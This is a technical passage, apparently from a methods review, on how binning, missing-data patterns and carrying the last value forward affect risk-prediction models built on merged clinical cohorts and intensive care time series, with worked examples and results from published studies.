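| 1 year | 0% | 75% | 50% | 55% | 0% |
| 2 years | 0% | 50% | 0% | 30% | 22% |
| 4 years | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 44% |

*A Survey on Principles, Models and Methods* (2020) describes the same trade-off in general terms, with wider windows leaving fewer gaps but merging more values. The trade-off can appear on a much larger scale in hospital data. *MissHyper* (Ma and Tan, 2026) used two intensive care datasets, each with about 300 recorded values per patient. One has 36 variables in hourly steps, and a table long enough for its longest record would be 18% full for the average patient. The other has 100 variables in one-minute steps, and a table built the same way would be 0.3% full.

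Calling these empty cells missing data is a little misleading, since Study B, for example, did not lose a blood pressure reading for year 2. *Set Functions for Time Series* (2019) points out that missing data presuppose a list of values that someone could have observed, while a time series may have no typical number of observations. Sisk and colleagues make a similar distinction for routine care, between missing data and measurements that nobody intended to take.

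The choice of cell width is therefore a modelling decision. *Informative Missingness to Generate Irregular Clinical Time Series* (2026) used four-hour cells for laboratory tests to limit "artificial missingness". A single trial can often take its grid from its protocol, as *Toward Joint Prediction of a Longitudinal Marker and a Terminal Event* (2026) did with a heart failure trial that had six-month steps. A merged cohort has no such natural step, so trying several grids and comparing the predictions for new patients, as the same paper recommends, seems the least an analyst should do.

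Analysts also need a rule for cells that contain several values. *Missingness-Aware Prior-Data Fitted Network for Irregular Clinical Time-Series* (2026) keeps the latest value, whereas the SurvBench software averages them. In a four-year cell, the Study A participant's blood pressure becomes 147 under the first rule and about 146 under the second. Neither number shows that the pressure rose from 142 to 150 and then fell slightly. *Temporal Dynamic Embedding for Irregularly Sampled Time Series* (2025) lists the loss of exact measurement times as another drawback of binning, besides empty and crowded cells.

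Losing the exact measurement times can reverse the apparent order of events. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, studied intensive care patients on continuous insulin. Staff measure a patient's glucose and then adjust the insulin rate. Standard pipelines match each adjustment with the glucose from the previous time window, so that a model never uses a measurement taken after the decision. But if the reading that prompted the adjustment falls in the same window, it appears to come afterwards, and the high glucose looks like a result of the extra insulin. Grouping the data into windows reversed the apparent order for more than 70% of the pairs of readings and adjustments that shared a window. Averaging also hid many episodes of abnormally high or low glucose.

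Frost and colleagues then trained models that recommend insulin doses on data from 30 simulated patients with diabetes. With four-hour windows, the models performed up to 60% worse than models trained on the original timings. The usual retrospective check, run on the same binned data, did not reveal this loss and gave results 1.5 to 3 times better than the models achieved. These models choose treatments, so the size of the loss does not apply to risk prediction, but binning can also reverse the order of events in risk data. Suppose a Study A participant has a heart attack in year 2 and then starts drugs that lower the blood pressure reading taken in year 3. If a four-year cell keeps the latest value, the model trains on a reading taken after the event it is supposed to predict.

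### Changes between visits

A finer grid prevents such mix-ups, but it cannot recover what happened between visits. Suppose the biomarker sometimes rises sharply for three months and then returns to normal, and that these rises increase the risk of disease. A yearly visit catches a quarter of them, and a four-yearly visit catches one in sixteen. Most people who have a rise therefore have only normal readings in the data, so the network learns a weak effect for the rises and underestimates the risk of nearly everyone who has one. A record without a rise is also weaker evidence that none occurred in Study B than in Study A.

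Sparse visits make it hard to tell which of two variables changed first. *ITSY* (2026), which tries to infer causes from irregular series, cites earlier theoretical work on this problem in data collected at fixed, widely spaced intervals. If a rise in a biomarker increases blood pressure a month later and both then settle, visits four years apart will almost never show the sequence.

Slower trends can still be detected, but the same estimated slope is stronger evidence when the visits are further apart. Suppose each blood pressure reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The difference between two readings then has an error of about 7 points, so the estimated slope has an error of about 7 points a year if the visits are one year apart and 1.8 if they are four years apart. An apparent rise of 5 points a year could easily be noise in Study A, with yearly visits, but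 is strong evidence of a real trend in Study B, with visits every four years. A network can distinguish these cases only if its inputs include the time between visits, and even then it must learn a separate weighting for each interval.

Summarising how measurements change over time can improve prediction. Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, trained models on 7,762 intensive care patients from one hospital to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of measurements, then tested them on 43,878 patients from 204 hospitals in eICU, an American database. A model that used mainly the latest readings had an AUC of 0.790, and adding summaries of severity, trend and variability raised it to 0.819. Intensive care staff take measurements often enough for such summaries, but a cohort with two or three visits per person has much less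 data to summarise.

### Variables that nobody measured together

Measuring variables at different times causes a different problem when the effect of one variable depends on another. Ma and Tan give the example of a moderately fast pulse, which may mean something different when blood pressure and oxygen are low. A model can learn this only from patients who had all three measured at about the same time.

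In an extreme case, some participants have only a blood pressure reading and the others only a biomarker value. Half the people have high blood pressure, half have a high biomarker, and the two are unrelated. The event rate is 20% among people with high blood pressure and 10% among the rest, and the rates are the same for high and low biomarker values. At least two sets of risks for the four combinations of blood pressure and biomarker fit these data exactly.

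| Person | Risk if the effects add up | Risk if only the combination matters |
|---|---|---|
| Neither high | 5% | 10% |
| One high | 15% | 10% |
| Both high | 25% | 30% |

In both columns, the average risk is 20% among people with high blood pressure and 10% among everyone else. More participants would not show which column is correct, because each one supplies only one of the two variables. The data also don't show that the variables are unrelated. If the same people were high on both, a risk of 20% for them and 10% for everyone else would fit too. A neural network would still estimate a risk for every combination, but its design and training settings would determine which of the possible answers it gave.

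Real cohorts are usually less extreme, since many people have both variables measured, but in different years. These pairs are less useful the faster the variables change. If a variable's values one year apart have a correlation of 0.9, and each year's change is independent of earlier ones, the correlation is 0.81 after two years and 0.66 after four. When the zero-order hold pairs this year's blood pressure with a four-year-old biomarker value, it therefore weakens any joint effect the network can find.

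When some measurements are simultaneous, keeping them together helps. Ma and Tan's network combines all the measurements taken at one moment before it processes the rest of the record. On three intensive care datasets, it forecast later measurements more accurately than a similar network without that step. They did not test whether it also predicts deaths better.

### How often people are measured

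In routine care, the number and timing of a patient's measurements can indicate how sick the patient is. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, used a standard rating of general health to compare 10,000 patients who had anaesthesia. Patients in class 4, who had severe disease, had laboratory results on 5.05 times as many days as the healthy patients in class 1. Researchers who keep only patients with "enough" data will therefore select sicker patients. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* lists the same pattern among its sources of bias, and *MILM* (2026) found that patients who died were observed more frequently.

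In the largest early demonstration, *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) examined which of 272 common laboratory tests predicted whether a patient was alive three years later. They used the records of all 669,452 eligible patients seen at two Boston hospitals in one year, 2005 to 2006, and adjusted for age, sex and race.

Simply having had the test was significantly associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests (86%). Patients who had the test were more likely to die for 211 of these tests and less likely to die for the other 22, which included cholesterol and prostate tests that the hospitals typically ordered at routine check-ups. A test in a patient's record can therefore indicate either illness or a healthy person's routine appointment, depending on the test.

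Agniel and colleagues then compared how well a test's result and its timing predicted survival. Timing included the hour, the day of the week and the time since the previous test of the same kind. For 174 tests, the result, the timing or both improved on predictions from age, sex and race, and for 118 of these (68%) timing predicted survival better than the result did. Among 210 tests with a previous measurement, the best single predictor was the time since the previous test for 76, the result for 56 and the hour of day for 47.

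Survival can be related to when a white blood cell count is taken as well as to its result. Three-year survival was 85.4% for patients with a normal count at 4 am and 93.0% for those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm. Doctors who order a blood test at 4 am are usually worried about the patient. Survival was also lower for patients with a normal count less than a day after their previous test (78.9%) than for those with a low count at least a year after it (97.4%).

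These models were deliberately simple, each using a single laboratory test, so timing would probably predict less in a model that also included diagnoses and other results. Whether the patient was in hospital or at a clinic explained some, but not all, of the effect of the hour. Agniel and colleagues wanted to measure the relative importance of timing, and their evidence on that is strong, at least for these two hospitals at that time.

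#### One gap with two meanings

A cohort study's protocol removes most of the information that visit timing would otherwise give about health. Study B recalls everyone after four years, so the interval between visits doesn't depend on a participant's health. In routine records, a four-year gap often means that neither the patient nor the doctor saw a reason for a visit.

In a merged dataset that contains both kinds of record, the same gap has two meanings. Suppose the pool also included routine records of 1,000 people with four-year gaps, 2% of whom had the event. Combining them with Study B's 6,000 people, 5% of whom had the event, would give an average rate of 4.6%. A network given only the gap would predict 4.6% for all 7,000 people, which is more than double the true risk for those from routine care.

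Study protocols can mislead a network even when the pool contains no routine records. Each study has its own measurement schedule, so a network could identify the study from the time column as reliably as from the empty columns, and reach the same AUC of 0.67. If a practice then invited every healthy adult to a yearly check-up, the network would predict Study A's 20% risk for people whose true risk is 5%. Restricting the pool to variables that every study measured does not prevent this, because the times of the blood pressure measurements alone reveal the schedule.

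In Pike's study of real patients, adding the frequency and timing of measurements to the model raised the AUC from 0.870 to 0.876 among 21,682 later patients at the training hospital. In the eICU hospitals, it made no clear difference (0.819 without these features and 0.818 with them). When Pike gave every hospital equal weight, these features made the predictions slightly but significantly worse.

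Yet the same features helped when Pike trained on eICU and tested on hospitals left out of training, and they still helped when those models were applied to the single hospital. This held even when Pike cut the training sample to 7,762 patients. The variety of measurement practices in the training data may therefore matter more than the amount of data, but the databases also differ in their patients, and Pike could not separate the two effects.

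Pike also deleted about three quarters of each patient's measurements in different ways and measured the effect on log loss, a penalty that grows as a model gives a lower probability to what happened. Keeping measurements spread over the 48 hours gave a lower log loss than keeping the same number at random, by 0.007 for the model with trends and 0.043 for the one that also used timing. Both models had a log loss of about 0.295 on complete records. The comparison is not a pure test of timing, because the choice of measurements also changes the information a model has about the patient.

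### A controlled test of sampling shifts

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalization Under Sampling Pattern Shifts in Irregular Time Series*, built a benchmark, HAR-C, that separates the two. It uses smartphone sensor recordings of people's movements, not patient data. Each recording lasts 2.56 seconds and has six sensor channels with 128 time steps, and the model must classify it as one of six activities.

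Kim and colleagues kept 20% of the values in every recording, or 150 values. In the training data, they chose 25 random time steps and kept all six channels at each one. In the test data, they changed when or in which channels the values fell. The underlying movements and the number of values stayed the same, so a drop in accuracy had to come from the sampling pattern. Guessing would be right about 17% of the time.

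| Sampling pattern in the test recordings | Standard training | MLDG | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random steps, as in training | 79.9% | 84.0% | 84.1% |
| Evenly spaced steps | 81.0% | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| Channels desynchronised | 68.9% | 75.4% | 82.8% |
| Channels sampled at different rates, fixed version | 54.1% | 58.9% | 74.9% |
| Channels sampled at different rates, random version | 54.5% | 56.5% | 74.7% |
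| Mostly early steps | 67.3% | 74.7% | 81.3% |
| Mostly late steps | 61.1% | 71.2% | 79.2% |
| Mostly middle steps | 65.1% | 74.8% | 81.0% |

MLDG was the best of twelve existing methods for making models work in new settings, and PRISM is Kim and colleagues' own method. With standard training, accuracy fell by 11 points when the channels no longer shared their time steps and by about 25 points when they had different sampling rates. The network in the table fills the gaps with zeros, but more specialised designs also lost accuracy. GRU-D, which Che and colleagues designed for clinical series with gaps, fell from 81.3% to 46.9% in the random version of the different-rates test. The network from *Set Functions for Time Series*, which does not use a grid, fell from 72.9% to 34.2%.

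Performance under desynchronisation probably fell mostly because the pattern was unfamiliar, not because information was missing. PRISM scored 82.8% on the same desynchronised recordings, nearly as high as on the familiar pattern, so the values still contained most of what a model needed to recognise the activity.

#### Sampling patterns tied to the answer

The second experiment simulated the link between illness and monitoring. Kim and colleagues gave each of the six activities its own sampling pattern and varied how often the pattern matched the activity during training, from chance up to a strong association. At an association strength of 0.9, a network with standard training was 94.0% accurate on test recordings whose pattern matched the true activity, 58.0% when the pattern was uninformative, and 42.6% when it pointed to a different activity. The network had learned to rely on the pattern,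 so it would have scored well on a test set with the same association.

Existing methods helped little when this association was the same in every training group and reversed only in the test group, because they rely on relations that stay stable across the training groups. Merged cohorts may have the same weakness. If every contributing hospital monitors sicker patients more closely, the network cannot learn from the pooled data that another clinic might not do so.

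Kim and colleagues also looked for the shortcut in real patients, using 30,674 intensive care stays from eICU with 11 variables over 24 hours. Staff had recorded 38.5% of the possible values. A model that received only the mask, with no measured values, predicted death in hospital with an AUC well above 0.5, but it performed markedly worse in a different region of the United States. How often staff recorded each variable differed considerably between hospitals, which fits the explanation that the mask's meaning changed. The regions' patients may also have differed, so this is weaker evidence about the cause than the sensor experiment, though the setting is much closer to clinical prediction.

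#### What PRISM gains

PRISM trains a network in two stages. In the first, one part of the network learns to reconstruct measured values that the method has hidden, and another learns to reconstruct the mask, which records which values are present. Neither part is given the outcome, so neither can yet learn to predict it from the pattern of missing values. In the second stage, the method makes four copies of each record with different random deletions and trains the network on the copy it predicts worst. A shortcut that depends on one pattern tends to fail in at least one copy.

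On the sensor data, PRISM's average accuracy over all eight patterns was 80.6%, compared with 72.7% for MLDG and 66.5% for standard training. Most of the gain came from simple steps. The first stage raised accuracy to 72.0%, adding the randomly thinned copies raised it to 79.6%, and learning from the worst copy added one more point. In eICU, with each region held out in turn, PRISM raised the average AUC from 0.797 to 0.825. The first stage provided most of this improvement. Removing the part that learns the mask reduced the AUC only to 0.823, so a separate summary of the sampling pattern added very little.

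PRISM did not remove the shortcut. When the pattern pointed to the wrong activity, PRISM's accuracy was 49.1%, compared with 42.6% for standard training, and it followed the misleading pattern about half the time. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the random deletions should ideally resemble the changes a model will encounter, which nobody knows in advance. They measured only accuracy and ranking, so PRISM's effect on calibration is unknown.

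Pike's results support training on thinned records but also show a drawback. Timing features stopped helping a model trained on complete records when it was given records with only half or a quarter of their measurements. Retraining on similarly thinned records made the timing features useful again, but the model retrained on records with a quarter of their measurements then did worse on complete records.

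Thinning is harder to apply to a merged cohort because each visit schedule may belong to one study with its own event rate. Randomly deleting some of Study A's visits would make some of its participants' records look like those from Study B or Study C, which weakens the link between schedule and risk. But thinning cannot add visits to Study B, so every record with yearly visits would still come from Study A. To break the link completely, the analyst would have to reduce every study to one visit every four years, discarding 44% of the pool's blood pressure readings.

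## Carrying the last value forward (zero-order hold)

Cutting every study back to the sparsest visit schedule would discard 44% of the pool's blood pressure readings, so most analysts keep the readings and fill the gaps between them. The usual filler is the last measured value. Engineers call this a zero-order hold because the filled curve is a polynomial of order zero, which is a constant, between one reading and the next. Statisticians call it last observation carried forward. The held value at time t is

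x̃(t) = x(t′),

where t′ is the time of the latest reading at or before t. Plotted over time, the result is a staircase that is flat between visits and jumps at each one. Survival models can use it directly. In the version that *The use of repeated blood pressure measures for cardiovascular risk prediction* describes, a person's hazard depends on the blood pressure from their latest examination, which stays constant until the next one.

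Four other methods of filling in missing values are common. The Study A participant in the earlier table had a biomarker value of 3.1 in year 0 and 4.0 in year 3. If the training average is 2.5, the methods fill in the missing values for years 1 and 2 as follows.

| Method | What it inserts | Year 1 | Year 2 | Uses the year 3 reading? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-order hold | The last value | 3.1 | 3.1 | No |
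| Mean filling | The training average | 2.5 | 2.5 | No |
| Decay towards the mean | The last value, moving halfway to the average every two years | 2.9 | 2.8 | No |
| Linear interpolation | A point on the line between the readings on either side | 3.4 | 3.7 | Yes |
| Backward filling | The next value | 4.0 | 4.0 | Yes |

In year 2, a doctor does not yet know that this participant's next reading will be 4.0, so a live model cannot use the last two methods for the current gap. It can use them for gaps that have already closed. In year 5, for instance, a line between the year 0 and year 3 readings uses only past data. *Missingness-Aware Prior-Data Fitted Network for Irregular Clinical Time-Series* follows this rule, using linear interpolation to reconstruct past values and the hold to forecast.

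Retrospective data make the rule easy to break because the later readings are already in the file. In *A Statistical Approach for Modeling Irregular Multivariate Time Series with Missing Observations* (2026), linear interpolation fills each gap using the nearest readings before and after it. If a variable has only one reading, the method copies it into every empty cell, including the earlier ones. This is harmless for a model that predicts only after the whole record is complete, but training a model that predicts year by year on the same table leaks future readings into its inputs.

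In a cohort study, the leak can also reveal who survived. Suppose two Study B participants both have a blood pressure of 131 in year 4. One dies in year 6, and the other returns in year 8 with a reading of 135. Linear interpolation gives the survivor 132 in year 5, while the person who died stays at 131 because they have no later reading. A network trained on many such records can learn that a sloping line means the person lived until the next visit. It would look accurate in testing but lose that advantage in a clinic, where the next reading hasn't been taken.

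### How wrong a held value is

The hold's error depends on how quickly the variable changes. Take a variable that is stable in the sense that its mean μ and variance s² stay the same over time, and let r be the correlation between two readings of the same person a given gap apart. The held value's error is the difference between the current value and the old one, so its variance is

s² + s² − 2rs² = 2s²(1 − r).

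Mean filling has an error variance of s², whatever the gap. The best straight-line guess is μ + r(old value − μ), which keeps a fraction r of the old reading's distance from the mean. The old reading accounts for a share r² of the variance, so the remaining error variance is s²(1 − r²). Putter and van Houwelingen (2016), in *Understanding Landmarking and Its Relation with Time-Dependent Cox Regression*, use the same two expressions for the expected current value and its variance when the readings are normally distributed.

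The hold has a smaller error than the mean only if 2(1 − r) is less than 1, meaning r is above one half. Its error is larger than that of the best guess by s²(1 − r)². The table shows a variable whose correlation halves every two years.

| Age of the reading | Correlation r | Error of the hold | Error of the mean | Error of the best guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.71 | 0.59s² | s² | 0.50s² |
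| 2 years | 0.50 | 1.00s² | s² | 0.75s² |
| 3 years | 0.35 | 1.29s² | s² | 0.88s² |
| 4 years | 0.25 | 1.50s² | s² | 0.94s² |

On a yearly grid, Study B has three empty cells between visits, which the hold fills with values that are one, two and three years old. Their average squared error is 0.96s², so the hold is barely better there than giving everyone the average value. In Study A, where a gap is usually a single skipped visit, the error is 0.59s².

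The hold has a smaller error for variables that change more slowly. If the correlation is 0.9 after one year and 0.66 after four, a value carried forward four years has an error of 0.69s². Putter and van Houwelingen also consider variables with lasting differences between people, for which the correlation falls towards a floor above zero. The floor equals the share of the variance that comes from those differences. If it is one half or more, the hold does no worse than the mean, however long the gap.

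A trend also biases the carried-forward values. If blood pressure rises by one point a year on average, four-year-old values are four points too low on average, and collecting more participants does not reduce this bias.

### How much weight an old value deserves

A model can tolerate inaccurate inputs if it weights them correctly. Let β be the correct weight for a fresh reading, meaning the change in a person's log-hazard for each unit of the variable. Someone whose old reading is one unit above the mean has an expected current value only r units above it, so the correct weight for the old reading is βr. Putter and van Houwelingen derive this result for Cox models. It is an approximation that works best when deaths are rare, because it ignores that people whose current values have risen most tend to die first.

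They also simulated a yes-or-no variable whose true weight was 1, and fitted a model that used each person's status at year 2 to predict all later deaths. The estimated weight averaged 0.50 when people switched from "no" to "yes" at a rate of 0.2 a year, and 0.83 when the rate was 0.05 a year.

In the example where the correlation halves every two years, a model trained on one-year-old values learns a weight of 0.71β. The right weight for four-year-old values is 0.25β, so the learned weight is nearly three times too large. Suppose β is 0.5 per standard deviation and a person with an average reading has a ten-year risk of 10%. For someone whose four-year-old reading was two standard deviations above average, the model predicts 19% when the right figure is 13%. For someone equally far below average, it predicts 5% instead of 8%. These errors partly cancel, so comparing the average predicted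 risk with the overall event rate could easily fail to reveal them.

A pooled model that doesn't include the age of each reading gives every reading the same weight. Suppose blood pressure behaves like this variable, and readings are one year old in Study A, two in Study C and four in Study B. If the studies have the same mean and spread, a pooled linear regression gives blood pressure a weight of 0.39β, the average of the studies' correct weights, weighted by the number of people in each. That is about half the correct weight for Study A's readings and more than one and a half times the correct weight for Study B's.

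If the network receives the time since the last reading as an input, it can learn to give older readings less weight. In a merged cohort, though, that time also identifies the study. Unless people miss visits, only Study B has readings more than two years old, so the network cannot determine whether old readings should get less weight or blood pressure matters less in Study B's population.

An analyst can correct for this without using the outcome by estimating r from repeated readings. Study A's yearly visits provide pairs of readings one, two, three and four years apart, enough to estimate r for each gap. Replacing every held value with μ + r(old value − μ) before training makes β the right weight however old the held value is. The method requires r to be similar in all the studies, which the analyst can check for at least the four-year gap using Study B's readings.

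The hold also carries forward any random measurement error in the last reading. *The use of repeated blood pressure measures for cardiovascular risk prediction* suggests using the average of all readings so far instead. For the Study A participant, whose blood pressure was 142, 150 and 147, the average in year 3 is 146, while the hold gives 147. Averaging reduces random error but gives weight to older values, so it suits a noisy variable that changes slowly.

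### What a filled column hides

If a study ran a test only at enrolment, the result fills one of each participant's ten yearly cells, so the column is 90% empty. The hold copies that result into the other nine cells, and the column then appears to have no missing values.

This has happened in HiRID, a public database from an intensive care unit in Bern. Mesinovic and Zhu's SurvBench software prepares four hospital databases and reports the share of time-varying cells that were empty before filling. That share was 7.2% for MIMIC-IV (intensive care units at a Boston hospital), 55.1% for MC-MED (Stanford's emergency department), 62.8% for eICU and 0.0% for HiRID. HiRID has no empty cells because SurvBench loads a release whose publishers had already carried values forward on a five-minute grid. SurvBench builds the mask from the empty cells it finds, so it marks every HiRID cell as measured.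 The same thing can happen in a merged cohort if one contributing team carries values forward before sharing its data, and the mask would then be wrong for that study alone.

Carrying the last value forward also makes people who weren't measured look stable. Suppose two Study A participants both have a blood pressure of 150 in year 2. One returns every year and always measures 150, while the other stops attending. Their filled-in records are identical, although there is good evidence of stability for the first participant and none for the second.

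Some studies carry values forward by design. *Bias of time‐varying exposure effects due to time‐varying covariate measurement strategies* discusses drug studies that record patients' other illnesses only at the start and when their treatment changes. If a patient stays on the same drug, these studies keep using the illnesses recorded at the start, even if the patient has since developed others.

The hold also moves every change to the date of the next visit. If changes can begin at any time and then persist, they appear in the data an average of six months late in Study A and two years late in Study B. Suppose a Study B participant's blood pressure rises in year 1 and they have a stroke in year 3. The held record shows the old, lower pressure at the time of the stroke, which weakens the link the model learns between blood pressure and stroke. *Application of multivariate joint modeling of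 longitudinal biomarkers and time-to-event data* gives the example of a hypothetical kidney patient who has blood tests at diagnosis and 2, 5, 6, 8 and 9 years later. Carrying each result forward holds the marker constant for up to three years at a time, although its true value may change between tests.

Before the first reading there is nothing to carry forward, so SurvBench uses the training average, as does *Missingness-Aware Prior-Data Fitted Network*. A column with no readings, such as Study B's biomarker, therefore contains only averages, even if the paper calls its method forward filling.

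### Continuous paths through the data

Some networks need a value at every moment, not just in every cell of a grid. One type is the neural controlled differential equation, which Kidger, Morrill and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Controlled Differential Equations for Irregular Time Series*, proposed for data with uneven timing. Like other networks that process records in sequence, it keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises the patient so far. Earlier networks based on ordinary differential equations also let the state change continuously, but the starting state fixed its whole course and later measurements could not correct it. In a controlled equation, the data drive the state:

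dz = f(z) dX.

Here z is the hidden state, X is the path of the patient's data, with time as one of its coordinates, and f is a neural network. Over a small step, the change in the state is f(z) multiplied by the change in the data. Each coordinate has its own effect, so a rise in blood pressure and the passing of a year change the state in different ways.

Because the equation needs the whole path, the analyst has to draw a curve through the readings. A common choice is a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of pieces that match in slope and curvature where they meet. This matching makes each piece depend on all the readings, including later ones. The Study B participant had readings of 128, 131 and 135 in years 0, 4 and 8, and a natural cubic spline, the standard version, passes through 129.4 in year 2. If the year 8 reading had been 155, the curve would pass through 127.5 in year 2. The network's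 input for year 2 therefore depends on a reading taken six years later.

Linear interpolation has the same fault when variables are measured at different times. The Study A participant has a blood pressure reading in year 2 but no biomarker value that year. Interpolation fills in 3.7, which depends on the value of 4.0 not measured until year 3.

Morrill, Kidger and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Controlled Differential Equations for Online Prediction Tasks*, looked for paths that are safe for live prediction. The hold uses only past readings, but its staircase jumps instantly at each visit, and the equation needs a path without breaks. Rectilinear interpolation solves this by moving along one direction at a time. For the Study A participant's blood pressure, the path runs through these points:

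(year 0, 142) → (year 2, 142) → (year 2, 150) → (year 3, 150) → (year 3, 147).

On the first leg, time advances while blood pressure stays at its held value. On the second, time stays fixed while blood pressure rises to the new reading. The path has no breaks and never uses a reading before it arrives. The passing of time can also change the state between visits, even while every measurement is held constant, so a network can learn to rely less on a reading as it ages. However, the path has twice as many legs as a straight-line one. The held values are also as out of date as before, and the network still has to learn from its training data how fast to discount them.

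Another option is a smooth curve whose slope at each reading comes from the interval before it. Each piece of the curve still depends on the reading at its end, so the model can predict at a visit but not between visits. Cheruvu and Rigoni (2025), in *RealDiffFusionNet*, compared this curve with the rectilinear path for forecasting lung capacity in people with pulmonary fibrosis. The typical error on normalised data was 0.257 with the rectilinear path and 0.291 with the smooth one. They had 176 patients and held out a tenth for testing, so the difference was measured on about 18 people.

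### Letting old values fade

Che and colleagues' network GRU-D responds to staleness directly. It fills a gap with

γ × last value + (1 − γ) × training average, where γ = exp(−max(0, wδ + b)).

Here δ is the time since the last measurement, and training sets w and b separately for each variable. As γ falls from 1 to 0, the filled-in value moves from the last measurement to the mean. Che and colleagues reasoned that the body tends to return many variables to a normal level, and that an old reading matters less as time passes. With w at 0.347 a year and b at zero, γ is 0.71 after one year and 0.25 after four. These values match the correlations in the worked example, so GRU-D would insert exactly the best guess. A negative b keeps the last value unchanged for a while before it starts to move toward the mean.

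However, γ is trained to predict the outcome, not to reconstruct the missing value. If long gaps are more common among healthy people, γ can reflect that pattern too, as Che and colleagues intended. The network also shrinks its hidden state as gaps lengthen and receives the mask as an input.

For most of the 33 variables in one intensive care dataset, the learned γ hardly changed over 24 hours, but it fell steeply for a few, including weight, blood acidity, temperature and breathing rate. The fall for weight is surprising because weight usually changes slowly, and it fits the suspicion that γ reflects more than how fast a variable changes.

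Che and colleagues compared four versions of the same type of network on two intensive care datasets. The figures are AUCs for predicting death in hospital, averaged over five splits of the data.

| Network | How it fills gaps | Extra inputs | MIMIC-III | PhysioNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU-mean | Training average | None | 0.819 | 0.820 |
| GRU-forward | Hold | None | 0.825 | 0.816 |
| GRU-simple | Training average | Mask and time since last reading | 0.838 | 0.816 |
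| GRU-D | Decay towards the average | Mask | 0.853 | 0.842 |

The differences between the hold and the average are smaller than the variation between splits, so these results do not show which is better. GRU-D beat the hold by 0.028 and 0.026. The comparison does not show how much of that gain came from treating old values correctly, because GRU-D also had the mask and a decay rate that could respond to informative gaps.

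In a merged cohort, the decay rates would have the same weakness as any other use of the time column, because the network would learn γ for the longest gaps almost entirely from Study B. GRU-D also lost much of its accuracy when Kim and colleagues changed the sampling pattern in their sensor recordings, which suggests that learned decay rates may not carry over to a new schedule.

### How the hold compares with other fillers

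The most detailed recent test of zero-order hold is the 2025 evaluation by Digitale and colleagues. They used records of 886 children on ventilators in one San Francisco intensive care unit, grouped into four-hour windows, with 18.2% of the cells empty. They first filled every gap to make a complete dataset, so that they had known values to score each filling method against. They then made 300 versions of this dataset with values deleted, varying the share deleted (about 10%, 18% or 36%) and how much the deletions depended on the missing values themselves.

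Carrying the last value forward had the lowest average error in every scenario. Its mean squared error was 0.41 lower than that of mean filling, compared with 0.33 lower for random forests and 0.26 and 0.22 lower for two regression methods. Digitale and colleagues divided each variable by its standard deviation, so mean filling should have an error of about 1 and the hold about 0.59. By the formula above, an error of 0.59 corresponds to a typical correlation of about 0.7 between a missing value and the one carried forward.

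As the formula also predicts, the hold's error was smaller for variables whose successive values were more strongly correlated (a correlation of −0.92 across variables), while the error of mean filling barely changed (−0.13).

Digitale and colleagues then used the filled data to predict whether a child would come off the ventilator successfully and what the child's blood pressure would be four hours later. The hold generally gave the best predictions, but only by an average of 1.28% (range −0.07% to 7.2%). For the ventilator outcome, filling with random forests gave a better AUC when 10% or 18% of the cells were empty, and the hold was better at 36%. For blood pressure, the choice of filler made almost no difference. The share of data missing mattered more than why it was missing.

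The experiment favoured the hold in one respect, because some of the "complete" data had been filled in by interpolation or by copying the nearest value, and carried-forward values naturally resemble such data. Digitale and colleagues checked this by scoring only the cells that staff had measured, and the hold and random forests still performed best.

The length of the gaps is a more serious limit for merged cohorts. Nurses in that unit assess children at least every four hours, and clinicians usually repeat a test if they expect an important change, so an unrepeated test is some evidence that little has changed. In Study B, the next reading comes after four years whether or not anything has changed. Digitale and colleagues contrast their data with primary care, where visits may be months or years apart.

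The hold did not stand out on natural gaps in routine hospital data. In *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records*, Gao, Albu and colleagues (2025) studied 30,862 periods in which patients at a Belgian hospital had a central venous catheter, a tube into a large vein. They predicted the risk of a bloodstream infection in the next seven days and updated it daily. Infections followed 3.1% of the catheter periods.

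Over 100 random splits of the data, filling with the median reached an average AUC of up to 0.776, and regression imputation, usually the worst method, reached 0.768. The hold was no better than the median. The best single method, adding indicators for which values were missing, reached 0.782. Median filling also did well on calibration, keeping the ratio of observed to predicted infections closest to 1 on most days from day 5 to day 12. The differences are small, and all of these results come from patients at the same hospital in the same two years.

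SurvBench uses the hold by default, on the grounds that a recent measurement remains the best estimate of the current value until the next one. That is close to true for its hospital data, where the input covers the first 24 hours of an intensive care stay and r from one hour to the next is likely to be high. After a gap of years, the best estimate is closer to the average.

By default, SurvBench also rescales each variable by its standard deviation after filling the gaps, which needs care in a merged cohort. In the invented pool, 60% of people have the average filled in for a missing biomarker value, which cuts the column's standard deviation to 63% of its true size. A reading one true standard deviation above the mean then becomes 1.58 on the model's scale. If a hospital that tests everyone recalculated the scaling from its own patients, the same reading would become 1.0, and the model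 would underestimate the biomarker's effect by more than a third. The hospital has to keep the training data's scaling, as SurvBench does for its own test patients.

### Why accurate filling may not improve predictions

In the study of ventilated children, mean filling had the largest error, yet boosted trees predicted the ventilator outcome almost as well with it as with the hold. Mean filling did worse in a linear model. Digitale and colleagues suggest that filling gaps with a constant creates a pattern that flexible models can exploit, as a network can with Study B's filled biomarker column. If they are right, the trees were partly predicting from which values were missing, and more accurate filling would have hidden that pattern.

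Gao and colleagues' results suggest a second reason. A random forest recovered more than half of the variation in most of the missing variables, but the predictions hardly improved. The 21 predictors explained little of who would develop an infection, so even perfect values might have added little. Also, a method that fills in missing values relies on the patient's other variables, most of which the prediction model already has.

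Cautious guesses also get better error scores, which can be unhelpful if a model needs to find extreme values. The best guess has the smallest average error because it pulls every value towards the mean. If 16% of people truly have a blood pressure more than one standard deviation above average, the hold also puts 16% above that level, though some are the wrong people. With a correlation of 0.5, the best guess puts only about 2% there. In a related result, *Curriculum-Aware Interpolate-then-Refine* (2026) found that methods that ignore the order of events when filling gaps scored poorly on average error but well on measures based on crossing a threshold.

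Two fillers with very different errors can lead to identical predictions. Suppose every reading in the training data is four years old. The hold has an error of 1.50s² and the best guess 0.94s², but each best guess is the held value multiplied by 0.25 plus a constant. If a regression gives the best guess a weight of β, it gives the held value a weight of 0.25β, so each patient's predicted risk is the same with either filler.

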